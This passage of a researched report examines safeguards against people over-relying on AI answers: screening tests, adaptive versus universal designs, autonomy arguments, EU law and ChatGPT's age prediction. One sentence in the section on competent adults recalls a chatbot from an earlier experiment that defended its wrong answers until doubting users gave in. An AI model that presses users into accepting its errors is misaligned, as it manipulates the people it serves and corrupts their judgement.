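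Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. None of the five patterns appeared in all three tasks, and they analysed each task separately, so the results don't show whether the same people over-relied in every task. The patterns also have explanations other than over-reliance. A 15-minute limit encourages anyone to paste quickly, and an expert may paste an answer unedited after checking it at a glance.

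Behaviour may still be a better guide than questionnaires because it is closer to what the safeguard is meant to prevent. Some habits also appear quickly. In the web-search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, most people checked either every answer or none.

### What a screening test would catch

Suppose a company uses a trait test to decide which AI users get extra protection. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, the 200 who accept the most wrong answers count as heavy over-reliers. Everyone takes the test, and the company flags the 200 people with the riskiest scores. If test scores and over-reliance both follow a normal distribution, the correlation between them determines how many of the heavy over-reliers the company flags.

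| Correlation | Heavy over-reliers flagged | Heavy over-reliers missed | Other users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 134 | 134 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 113 | 113 |
| 0.7 | 113 | 87 | 87 |

A correlation of 0.3 is respectable in psychology, and about as strong as the link Hubeny and colleagues found between CRT scores and telling true claims from false ones. Yet the test would miss two-thirds of the heavy over-reliers, and two-thirds of the people it flagged would be flagged wrongly. Flagging 400 people instead of 200 would catch about 114 of the heavy over-reliers, but the other 286 people would be flagged wrongly.

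Watching people work might detect over-reliance better. If over-reliance is normally distributed, the stability that Swaroop and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between the first ten minutes and the next ten, which would be enough to identify about 90 of the 200. But both measurements come from the same puzzles with the same AI on the same day. The correlation with over-reliance on another task a month later is unknown and probably lower.

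The line between heavy over-reliers and everyone else is also arbitrary. The person in 201st place accepts almost as many wrong answers as the person in 200th, so some people who are wrongly flagged would benefit from a safeguard nearly as much as those correctly flagged. The test's errors matter less if risk rises gradually than if over-reliers are a distinct group, but a gradual rise also weakens the case for singling anyone out.

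### Many people at moderate risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this problem in medicine in 1985. A "high-risk" strategy finds and treats the people most likely to fall ill, while a "population" strategy tries to lower everyone's risk a little. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* summarises Rose's argument that a large number of people at small risk may produce many more cases than a small number at high risk.

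In a recent example, *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* found that most people who later developed dementia had not been in the high-risk group. It also cites research on four dementia risk scores that did no better than age alone. When the cut-off was set to keep false alarms low, 84% to 91% of cases arose among people the scores had classed as normal.

The same arithmetic applies to AI answers. Suppose each of the 1,000 users gets ten wrong answers, and the 200 heavy over-reliers accept 80% of theirs while the other 800 accept 50%. The heavy over-reliers then make 1,600 errors and everyone else makes 4,000. If a test with a correlation of 0.3 flagged 200 people, a safeguard that halved their errors would prevent about 600 of the 5,600 errors. A weaker safeguard that cut everyone's errors by 11% would prevent about as many.

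If users accept more than 40% of wrong answers on average, the fifth who over-rely most can't be responsible for most of the errors, even if they accept every wrong answer they see. Average rates are higher than that in many experiments, including about 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study, among people who had opened the chatbot, and 86% in the programming study by Pitts and colleagues. In settings like these, Rose's argument holds whatever traits the heavy over-reliers have.

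Targeting heavy over-reliers can be the more efficient strategy if they make many of the errors, just as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* says of targeting a high-risk group in which many cases of a disease arise. If the 800 other users accepted only 10% of wrong answers, they would make 800 errors, while the heavy over-reliers would make 1,600. Perfect targeting with the same safeguard would then prevent a third of all errors. Targeting with the 0.3 test would prevent only about 14%, so this strategy also needs a good way to identify heavy over-reliers.

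Errors could also be concentrated among a few people because of how they use AI. People differ enormously in how often they ask an AI questions and in what they ask about. If 200 people each meet 50 wrong answers a year and the other 800 each meet five, and all of them accept half, the heavy users make 5,000 errors and the rest make 2,000. Usage is much easier to observe than a trait, so the company could find those 200 people from its records without a psychological test. Harm can also be concentrated by what people ask about, since a few people who ask about drug doses may face more of it than thousands who ask about films.

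Rose also separated the causes of individual cases from the causes of the overall rate, a distinction that *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* applies to software that targets individuals. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing smokers with one another would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease. Similarly, studies that give every participant the same wrong AI answers can show who is more susceptible, but not how many of the errors the AI caused.

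Protecting everyone also has drawbacks. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, those Rose listed include a worrying balance of benefit and risk, because each person has only a small chance of benefiting while everyone is exposed to any side effects. With AI answers, the most likely side effect is under-reliance, which is especially harmful when the AI is usually right.

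## Do safeguards fitted to the individual work better than the same safeguard for everyone?

The best-known universal safeguard is cognitive forcing, or making people think before they accept an AI's answer. The system may have people give their own answer first, hide its recommendation until they click for it, or make them wait a few seconds. These steps take time even from people who would have judged the answer well anyway. Fitting safeguards to individuals is meant to spare those people the delay while still protecting the ones who need it.

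### Who benefits when everyone has to think

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several cognitive forcing designs on decisions about nutrition. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when the AI simply displayed a recommendation and an explanation, but they liked the designs less. People high in need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) benefited more than people low in it. Partly because of that result, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that treats the two groups differently, described in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

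Giving everyone the same safeguard can widen the gap between users if it most helps those who already over-rely least. Suppose two people each see 100 wrong answers, and the one who enjoys thinking accepts 50 while the other accepts 60. If cognitive forcing cuts the first person's errors by 40% and the second person's by 10%, they end up accepting 30 and 54. Both are better off, but the gap has grown from 10 errors to 24. The benefit is probably uneven because cognitive forcing gives people a chance to think but doesn't make them want to think or make them better at it.

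People also respond differently to the same design. When Buçinca and colleagues offered 142 people an AI's recommendation on request, those high in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy thinking) asked for it 52% of the time, and those low in it 21%. For the second group, this was almost like having no AI, so they avoided its errors but also missed its right answers. Shaw and Nave found the opposite on reasoning puzzles, where people who enjoyed thinking opened the chatbot less often. Perhaps puzzles reward working alone, while the task in the first study, choosing exercises for a stranger, requires facts that people can't work out by thinking. Either way, designers can't assume that making AI available only on request will reduce its use among the same people in every task.

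Another design shows the AI's reasons but not its recommendation, so people must draw the conclusion themselves. In a later experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people low in need for cognition learned more about the subject with this design than when they also saw the recommendation, but they over-relied more. They may have thought about the AI's reasons and found them convincing. People high in need for cognition did not show this pattern.

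### Delayed advice about faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on the drawbacks of delaying advice. In three experiments in Germany, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict from the start on half of the pairs and could request it on the other half. They requested it for only 27% of those pairs. When the AI was right, people were slightly less accurate if they had to request the verdict, because they often made mistakes that seeing it would have prevented. When the AI was wrong, they were somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not significant. Overall accuracy was about the same. People who requested the verdict tended to follow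 it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, all 77 people saw the AI's verdict, but those in one condition had to ask if they wanted to see a score of how similar the faces were. People who asked followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, so they probably asked when they already doubted it. Overall accuracy again didn't improve.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs before seeing any advice, and the AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted theirs. They then switched to 16% of the wrong verdicts they saw, but rejected 41% of the right ones. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

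That conclusion fits the advice people saw, but the result reverses when cases where no advice appeared are included. On 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared to prompt them to look again. The published percentages imply that people's final decisions matched 38% of all the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 28% when the verdict was on the screen from the start. They went against 4.3% of its right verdicts, compared with 6.0%. By the agreement measure, this form of delay therefore increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Each participant judged only three pairs per condition that the AI got wrong, so the over-reliance figures are based on about 258 decisions each. Accuracy was 93.2% with delayed advice and 92.3% with immediate advice, which was not a significant difference.

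With an AI this accurate, under-reliance is usually the costlier error, since the model gave about twelve right verdicts for every wrong one.

### Finding over-reliers with two planted errors

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reuses the puzzles about medicines for sick aliens, in which over-reliance had been fairly stable within a 20-minute session. The system first asks two "probe" questions, which are easy puzzles with a deliberately wrong AI recommendation. Anyone who accepts enough of these wrong recommendations is classed as an over-relier. For each later puzzle, the system chooses whether to show the AI's recommendation immediately, after the person's first answer, or not at all.

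The researchers worked out the rules from their earlier data. People who over-rely on the AI see its recommendation immediately when it is confident and get no recommendation when it isn't. Everyone else usually sees the recommendation immediately, even when the AI is unsure, because careful people can check a wrong recommendation and sometimes save time by doing so. The exception is easy puzzles on which the AI is confident, where they answer before seeing the recommendation.

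In a first experiment with 147 people, two questions of the best probe type sorted people into the two halves with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality questionnaires didn't improve on that. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tried four types of probe on different participants, so it seems to come from about 37 people. They also defined over-reliers by everything people did in the first ten minutes, including their responses to the probes, and sorting people by their current behavior is easier than predicting what they will do later.

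Questionnaire scores were again inconsistently linked to over-reliance. In the first experiment, over-reliers scored lower on need for cognition. In the second, larger experiment, that difference was not significant, but over-reliers scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions.

The second experiment compared the fitted assistance with three alternatives in 526 people. The table shows the difference between people's accuracy and that of the AI alone, in percentage points. A correct but inferior medicine earned half a point.

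| Assistance after the probes | Over-reliers | Everyone else | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person's own group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Fitted to the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always shown immediately | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the assistance fitted to them than with any alternative. The other participants did about equally well with every type of assistance. Across all participants, the fitted assistance did not significantly improve accuracy, and it matched the ordinary practice of always showing the recommendation.

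Swaroop and colleagues didn't test a universal safeguard under that name, but the table allows a comparison with one. If everyone got the over-reliers' rules, the over-reliers would score +3 (first row) and the careful group +8 (second row). The average would be nearly +6, compared with +4 for the targeted version. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer targeting. The careful group also worked faster under the over-reliers' rules, at about 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51, and found that version of the AI more helpful.

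Fitted assistance may have made some careful people less careful. In the second half of the session, those who received it accepted 41% of the wrong recommendations they saw, compared with 18% for those who got the random mix. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that early variety taught people to check the AI, while constant immediate recommendations led some to copy it and others to ignore it. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment didn't measure under-reliance separately. Still, it suggests that a system can class someone as safe and then make them less careful.

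### Learning the rules from people's decisions

The system by Buçinca and colleagues chooses what help to give by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. Users had to pick the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as someone with osteoporosis who prefers to train indoors. Before each decision, the system considers the user's need for cognition, their score on three opening questions, the kind of problem, their record so far on that kind of problem, and whether the AI is right. These five facts define 64 possible situations, and in each the system can give no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request.

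To learn the rules, the software went through the decisions of the 142 people mentioned earlier, who had received the four kinds of help more or less at random. After each decision, it updated an estimate called Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of giving help a in situation s, and r is the reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number α sets how far each new decision moves the estimate, and γ sets how much weight goes to the value of the best help available in the next situation, s′. When the goal was accuracy, the researchers set γ to zero. Q is then roughly how often people answered correctly with that help in that situation, and the system picks the help with the highest Q. The 142 people made about 3,400 decisions, only about 13 for each combination of situation and help, so some of the rules must reflect chance.

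Even so, in experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who got the accuracy rules did better than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation, whatever their need for cognition. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy with the rules, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77% with the rules, compared with 73% for the AI. In that experiment, people who got the accuracy rules also did better than those who got explanations without recommendations and those who got help chosen at random.

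The researchers also tried to improve learning by rewarding the software for how well people later scored without AI. Compared with the accuracy rules, the resulting rules improved learning only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

Personality probably explains little of the gain in accuracy, since the accuracy rules for people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly. For both groups, the system mostly showed the recommendation when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it mostly withheld the recommendation or offered it on request, and people seldom asked. People accepted fewer wrong answers because they saw fewer, so the results don't show that anyone became better at spotting them. The experiments didn't measure under-reliance separately.

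Neither experiment included a group in which everyone had to answer first, or one in which everyone had to request the recommendation, so the results do not show that the method beats cognitive forcing. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) therefore overstated the findings when it announced that the method improved performance "more than any other type of AI support that's used today". In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a retitled version of the same work, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) conclude that one-size-fits-all support is not enough for the best results. The experiments support varying help from one question to the next, but they are much weaker evidence for varying it from one person to the next.

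The researchers gave both this system and the one with probe questions information that no real system has, namely which of the AI's answers were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A safeguard that helps with perfect information can do harm without it, even if it detects wrong answers fairly well. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a user accepts every answer they see and gets half the questions right without help. The user scores 90 if the system shows every answer, and 95 if it hides exactly the ten wrong ones. If it instead hides six of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, the user accepts the other 72 right answers and gets 12 of the 24 hidden questions right alone. The total is 84, which is six fewer than with no safeguard.

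*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user. It tries different kinds of support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts, and learns which ones help this person with which questions. According to the 2023 version of the paper, it records the person's answers, estimates how often they will be wrong with each kind of support, and updates the estimate after every answer. Modiste aims to reduce errors of all kinds, so it doesn't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

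Bhatt and colleagues used simulations to identify which patterns of expertise make personal rules better than rules learned from the whole population. Someone who is good at one subject and poor at another is an obvious candidate for personal rules. The researchers also report that personal rules were useful in experiments with real people, though with more qualifications than in the simulations. The approach requires knowing whether each answer was correct, and it assumes that people will keep responding to a kind of support as they did before. *Adjust for Trust* questions that assumption, because every right or wrong answer can change how much a person trusts the AI.

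### Responding to trust

In that paper, Srinivasan and Thomason adapt the safeguard to the user's current trust in the AI, which could work even if over-reliance is not a lasting trait. In their experiments, people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with an explanation supporting it. If it was above 8, the next answer came with reasons why it might be wrong.

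Trust made a large difference to whether doctors followed an AI's advice when diagnosing patients from written symptoms. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The experiments had 20 doctors in each condition for the diagnoses and 30 laypeople for school science questions. Srinivasan and Thomason report that supporting explanations at moments of low trust cut under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10% to 19%. Counterarguments at moments of high trust cut over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Both comparisons are with an AI that never adapted. These figures cover only cases where trust was low or high and the person had first disagreed with the AI. Gains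 across all disagreements were smaller.

Unlike the other teams, they also tested giving everyone the same safeguard constantly. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. Constant counterarguments helped less than well-timed ones, and when the AI was overconfident, they left highly trusting people worse off than having no safeguard. People may stop reading a warning that comes with every answer. This is the best evidence here that an adaptive safeguard can work better than a universal one, but it is only suggestive because the team tested whether the adaptive versions differed significantly from no safeguard, not from the constant versions.

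The safeguards can also change how much people trust the AI, which weakens the comparison. After the first few questions, the high-trust moments in one group may involve different people and different questions from those in another. With only 20 or 30 people per group, a few who always reported high trust could affect the results considerably.

A simpler version, which made people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer when their trust was high, also reduced over-reliance. But no group had to wait every time, so the experiment can't show whether a short wait for everyone would have worked as well. Telling distrustful people for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

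### From puzzles to real chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks with a simulated AI whose errors the researchers planted. The face-matching experiments used a real model, but it gave a one-word verdict, very different from a chatbot's reply. Bhatt and colleagues included a language model's predictions as one kind of support.

The last experiment in *Adjust for Trust* comes closest to testing a chatbot. In it, the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B helped 60 people with the science questions. Half got explanations and counterarguments according to their trust, and the other half got no safeguard. The table covers only cases where the person first disagreed with the model.

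| Measure | No safeguard | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but part of the benefit may have come from users seeing when the model's answers were inconsistent. To produce a counterargument, the software had the model answer each question ten times and looked for an attempt that reached the other answer. A counterargument appeared only when the ten answers disagreed, and that disagreement is a useful sign of a possible error for any user, trusting or not. Showing counterarguments to everyone might have worked just as well, but the experiment had no group in which everyone saw them.

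LLaMA-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024. Current chatbots rarely get school science questions wrong, so users are usually right to trust their answers, and a counterargument would mostly cast doubt on correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason similarly note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Yet their summary measure adds the over-reliance and under-reliance rates together, always giving them equal weight.

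An everyday chatbot would also lack the information that these systems depend on. Someone who asks about a rash or a contract doesn't rate their trust after each reply or find out immediately whether the reply was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been correct. Their best estimate correlated with people's trust ratings at 0.51, and none of their methods was good at detecting when trust was very high or very low. Probe questions would give a more direct signal, but only if the chatbot deliberately gave people wrong answers, which is harder to justify when the question is about their own health than when it is about a fictional alien patient.

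## What would targeted safeguards cost in autonomy?

A safeguard against over-reliance interferes with a user's choice to accept an answer by making them stop, look again or do without it. When only some users get the safeguard, the system also treats them as less able than others to decide for themselves. Both bear on autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life by their own judgement.

### The case for targeting

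Supporters of targeted safeguards first point to the burden that uniform ones place on people who don't need help. Suppose 1,000 users each get 20 AI answers a day, and the system makes everyone wait ten seconds before accepting each one. If 800 of them already judge answers well, those 800 together lose about 44 hours a day with no benefit. Government rules often have the same drawback, because officials can't write a different rule for each person. Korobkin's *Libertarian Welfarism* (2009) gives the example of airbags, which some buyers would rather do without so that they could afford a trip. A mandate that helps many people therefore also harms many. Software can apply a different rule to each user, provided it can tell users apart.

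*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) proposes "asymmetric paternalism" as a standard for policies that interfere with people for their own good. A policy meets the standard if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else. Targeted safeguards look like an ideal case, because careful users would never encounter them.

But universal safeguards meet the same standard if they impose little burden. Enrolling all staff in a pension unless they opt out and giving all buyers a few days to cancel a purchase are familiar examples of asymmetric paternalism. Both apply to everyone, and people who know what they want lose almost nothing. A visible link to the source of an AI's claim works the same way. Targeting has an advantage only when the safeguard would bother careful users, as a forced delay or a hidden answer would.

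Supporters also argue that some users have little autonomy to lose. Someone who accepts every answer without examining it has arguably stopped deciding what to believe, so making them reconsider an answer returns that decision to them.

This argument draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people only from choices that aren't fully voluntary, for example because they don't know an important fact. Hard paternalism also overrides voluntary choices. Feinberg was writing about criminal law. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he accepted self-harm as a reason for a ban when the harm would be substantially nonvoluntary, but never when the person had voluntarily accepted the risk. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* calls soft paternalism "morally uncontroversial". *Paternalism*,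 by Coons and Weber, reports that Feinberg even doubted it was paternalism.

In the best-known example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Someone who asks a chatbot for a safe dose of a medicine doesn't want a false answer either, so stopping them from acting on one doesn't seem to override their will.

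The comparison has a weakness, though, because a chatbot that could detect a wrong answer could correct it. Usually the system can detect at most that some of its answers are wrong and that this user rarely checks them. That is more like a bridge that fails on one crossing in fifty. Mill thought that when the danger is uncertain, we should warn an adult and then let him cross.

Soft paternalism therefore justifies protecting a user who thinks the AI never makes mistakes, but not one who knows how often it does and still prefers not to check. The two may accept exactly the same wrong answers, so a system that targets people by their over-reliance rate can't distinguish them and will sometimes override a voluntary choice.

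### Competent adults and reasonable trust

Mill held that a competent adult's own good is never enough to justify coercion, partly because people know their own circumstances best. A chatbot user knows whether a fact is for a pub quiz or a court filing, but the chatbot doesn't have that information.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill was too optimistic, because people overlook consequences, follow passing desires and give in to subtle manipulation by others. Some chatbots manipulate users in this way, such as the one in an earlier experiment that defended its errors until users who doubted them gave in. But if ordinary human weaknesses make a choice less than voluntary, soft paternalism allows a safeguard for nearly everyone, and Hart's argument no longer supports targeting particular users.

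A better reply to Mill is that most of these safeguards aren't coercive. A prompt with a "skip" button leaves the decision with the user. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein says that supporters of nudges (mild steering that people can ignore) think those who reject one may well have good reasons, but might still back mandates and bans where the evidence is very strong. Mill's objection is weak against a safeguard that takes one click to dismiss, and much stronger against a system that withholds answers from an adult who asks for them.

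Accepting answers without checking them can also be sensible. Suppose an AI is wrong twice in 100 answers, and checking an answer takes two minutes and always exposes an error. Checking all 100 takes 200 minutes and catches two mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding the average mistake is worth more than 100 minutes of the user's time. That could easily be true for drug doses but isn't for film trivia. People who decide to rely on a good source are still using their own judgement, as they do when they follow a map.

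This defence works only if users have a fair idea of how often the AI is wrong, and people often don't, as in the experiments on film details. That is a good reason for the company to tell users where an AI tends to fail and to add safeguards to questions where mistakes are serious, and it can do both without sorting its users.

### The insult of being classed as a poor thinker

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described this kind of insult in 1999, when she criticised theories of justice that would compensate people for having less talent. She imagined the state enclosing a letter with each cheque to explain that the recipient's abilities were too meagre to earn much. She argued that no self-respecting citizen could accept help on those terms. Leaving out the letter wouldn't remove the insult, because the policy would still rest on a judgement that some people are inferior.

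A chatbot that slowed down only users who scored low on a thinking test would draw the same complaint. Hiding the reason would spare their feelings but also stop them from challenging the decision.

Anderson did not object to seat-belt laws. They restrict a trivial liberty, and people can support them as protection against their own thoughtlessness. They also apply to every driver, so nobody can infer from them that the state thinks poorly of their intelligence. An AI safeguard that applies to every user has the same advantage.

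The best reply is that help fitted to the individual needn't be demeaning. Opticians prescribe different lenses to different people, and hardly anyone takes offence. But people go to an optician because they want to see better, and the eye test measures what the lenses correct. A chatbot can come closer to the optician's case by describing what someone did instead of what they are like. The user can check a statement such as "You have pasted five answers without opening a source". A short test is far from enough to justify telling someone "You are a poor judge of AI answers", because traits predict over-reliance only weakly.

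### Unfairness to careful people

If a company decides that people over 65 need protection, its chatbot might hide drug information from a retired pharmacist until she has given her own answer. She would be restricted because of mistakes that other people make, or that the company expects them to make. Trait tests have the same fault, since even a reasonably good test would mostly flag people who don't over-rely heavily on AI.

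Almost every rule with a cut-off treats someone unfairly in this way. A minimum driving age holds back careful 15-year-olds, and most people accept that because judging each teenager separately would be expensive and at least as error-prone. This defence is good when the groups differ, the burden is small and exemptions are easy to get. Age limits for the young are also easier to defend because everyone is subject to them for a while and then outgrows them, whereas a low score on a thinking test could count against a person for life.

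Extra safeguards for older adults fail the first condition, because there is no good evidence that older people accept more wrong AI answers than younger people do. The safeguards would burden the pharmacist and might not help her age group.

### Watching people in order to protect them

A system can't identify users who over-rely on AI without collecting information about them, such as their test answers, what they copy or how long they spend reading. A list of people who readily believe false statements would be valuable to fraudsters and some advertisers. If the list leaked, or the company decided to use it differently, the people it was meant to protect would be at greater risk of harm.

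A simple trigger can avoid most of this. Software on the user's own device could count how many answers the user had pasted unread, show a prompt after the fifth and delete the count at the end of the session, all without identifying the user. This works only for safeguards that respond to what the user is doing at the time. Behaviour in one session is weak evidence about the next month, so a company would need records from many days and many kinds of task to identify people who over-rely persistently, and more records to identify them more accurately.

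### What European law allows

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their likely behaviour. A score for over-reliance would count as profiling. The GDPR allows profiling, but a company needs a legal basis for it, must tell people about it and may collect only the data it needs. If that legal basis is the company's "legitimate interests", users have a right to object to the profiling.

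The GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A ten-second delay is probably too minor to qualify, but withholding medical answers might qualify. Any score that revealed a cognitive impairment would also involve health data, which gets extra protection. Some of these rules may change, since Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that proposed amendments were still going through the EU's legislative process.

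The EU's AI Act deals with vulnerable people more directly. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only when the exploitation materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Amendments in 2026 added two other prohibited practices and left this ban in place.

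According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, one example is a system that targets older people with deceptive offers by exploiting reduced cognitive capacity. The ban doesn't extend to other vulnerable groups. Loneliness falls outside it because anyone can be lonely, and an ordinary dislike of hard thinking presumably does too. (The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) points out.)

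Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerable people but doesn't create a duty to protect them, just as a law against stealing from blind people doesn't oblige anyone to install audible crossings. A chatbot that gives everyone the same unintentional error doesn't exploit a 75-year-old who believes it, so the article doesn't require the company to give that person an extra warning.

The two can be hard to tell apart in serious cases. In the guidelines, the European Commission describes a well-being chatbot that exploits individual vulnerabilities and pushes some users into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. Even if the provider intended no harm, it could breach the neighbouring ban on manipulation if it didn't take suitable steps to prevent that harm. That gives companies a reason to look out for susceptible users, but only where the chatbot itself distorts their behaviour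 and significant harm is likely.

The ban also doesn't prevent companies from targeting people to protect them. The guidelines allow banks to use AI that considers a customer's age or economic situation, if the system is designed to protect and support vulnerable customers and complies with other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination. A chatbot company could probably rely on the same reasoning.

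Consumer law comes closer to over-reliance. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity". When a trader could foresee that a practice would distort the decisions only of such a group, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. This rule too restricts what traders may do to credulous people, but doesn't require anyone to identify and protect them.

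### Duties to protect children

Platforms have a duty to protect children. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires online platforms open to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The smallest companies are exempt. Under the same article of the DSA, platforms don't have to process extra personal data to work out who is a minor, so lawmakers had seen that protection could become a reason for surveillance.

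The duty covers online platforms, and not every chatbot is one. But in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services that face closer scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Under the DSA, listed services must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to minors.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, from September 2026, would add rules to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that it would bar children under 13 from opening social media accounts. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the EU's technology commissioner said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. That restriction aims to prevent emotional dependence, which is a different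 problem from believing wrong answers.

Courts can still object to how a government protects children. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s, Inside Privacy reports. The Council found that the ban disproportionately limited free expression and that lawmakers had failed to protect privacy during the age checks, which everyone, including adults, would have had to go through.

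### How ChatGPT guesses its users' ages

Age is the one trait that a major chatbot provider openly uses to decide who gets extra protection. In January 2026, OpenAI began a global rollout of software that predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age they gave, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about as a signal. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave when signing up.

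The company makes the standard argument for targeted safeguards, that identifying minors lets it "treat adults like adults" instead of limiting everyone (quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification*).

When the software moves an adult's account into the teen version, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt, and the account settings display the age category. Adults can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections or prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. This process is more open than most profiling, but apart from emailing an objection, users can avoid age prediction only by providing stronger evidence of who they are.

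According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many adults mistakenly placed in teen mode resent being misidentified and having to give more personal details to correct the error more than they mind the extra click. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier YouTube system also flagged a great many adults.

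Even a good predictor would put many adults in teen mode when most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the accounts in teen mode would belong to adults.

The protections OpenAI lists have little to do with over-reliance. They reduce exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, but they would not help a teenager notice a wrong answer about chemistry.

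### Five designs compared

The table compares five ways to decide who gets a safeguard. For age, the entries on what users can see and refuse describe ChatGPT's system.

| Who gets the safeguard | What it collects | Whom it gets wrong | Can users see it? | Can users refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing about the user | Slows down careful users | Yes | If it has an off switch |
| Those who choose it | One setting | Misses people who don't realise they over-rely | Yes | Yes |
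| Those whose behaviour triggers it | Clicks, copying, reading time | Flags experts who check at a glance; misses people who question the AI and then give in | If the prompt gives its reason | If they can dismiss the prompt |
| Those with a risky score on a trait test | Test answers and a stored score | Misses most heavy over-reliers and flags many other people | If they knowingly take a test, but not if software infers the score | They can skip the test, but the company might then assume the worst |
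| Those in an age group | Birth date or usage patterns, sometimes a selfie or ID | Flags careful people in the group and adults who seem younger | Yes, in the account settings | Only by proving their age |

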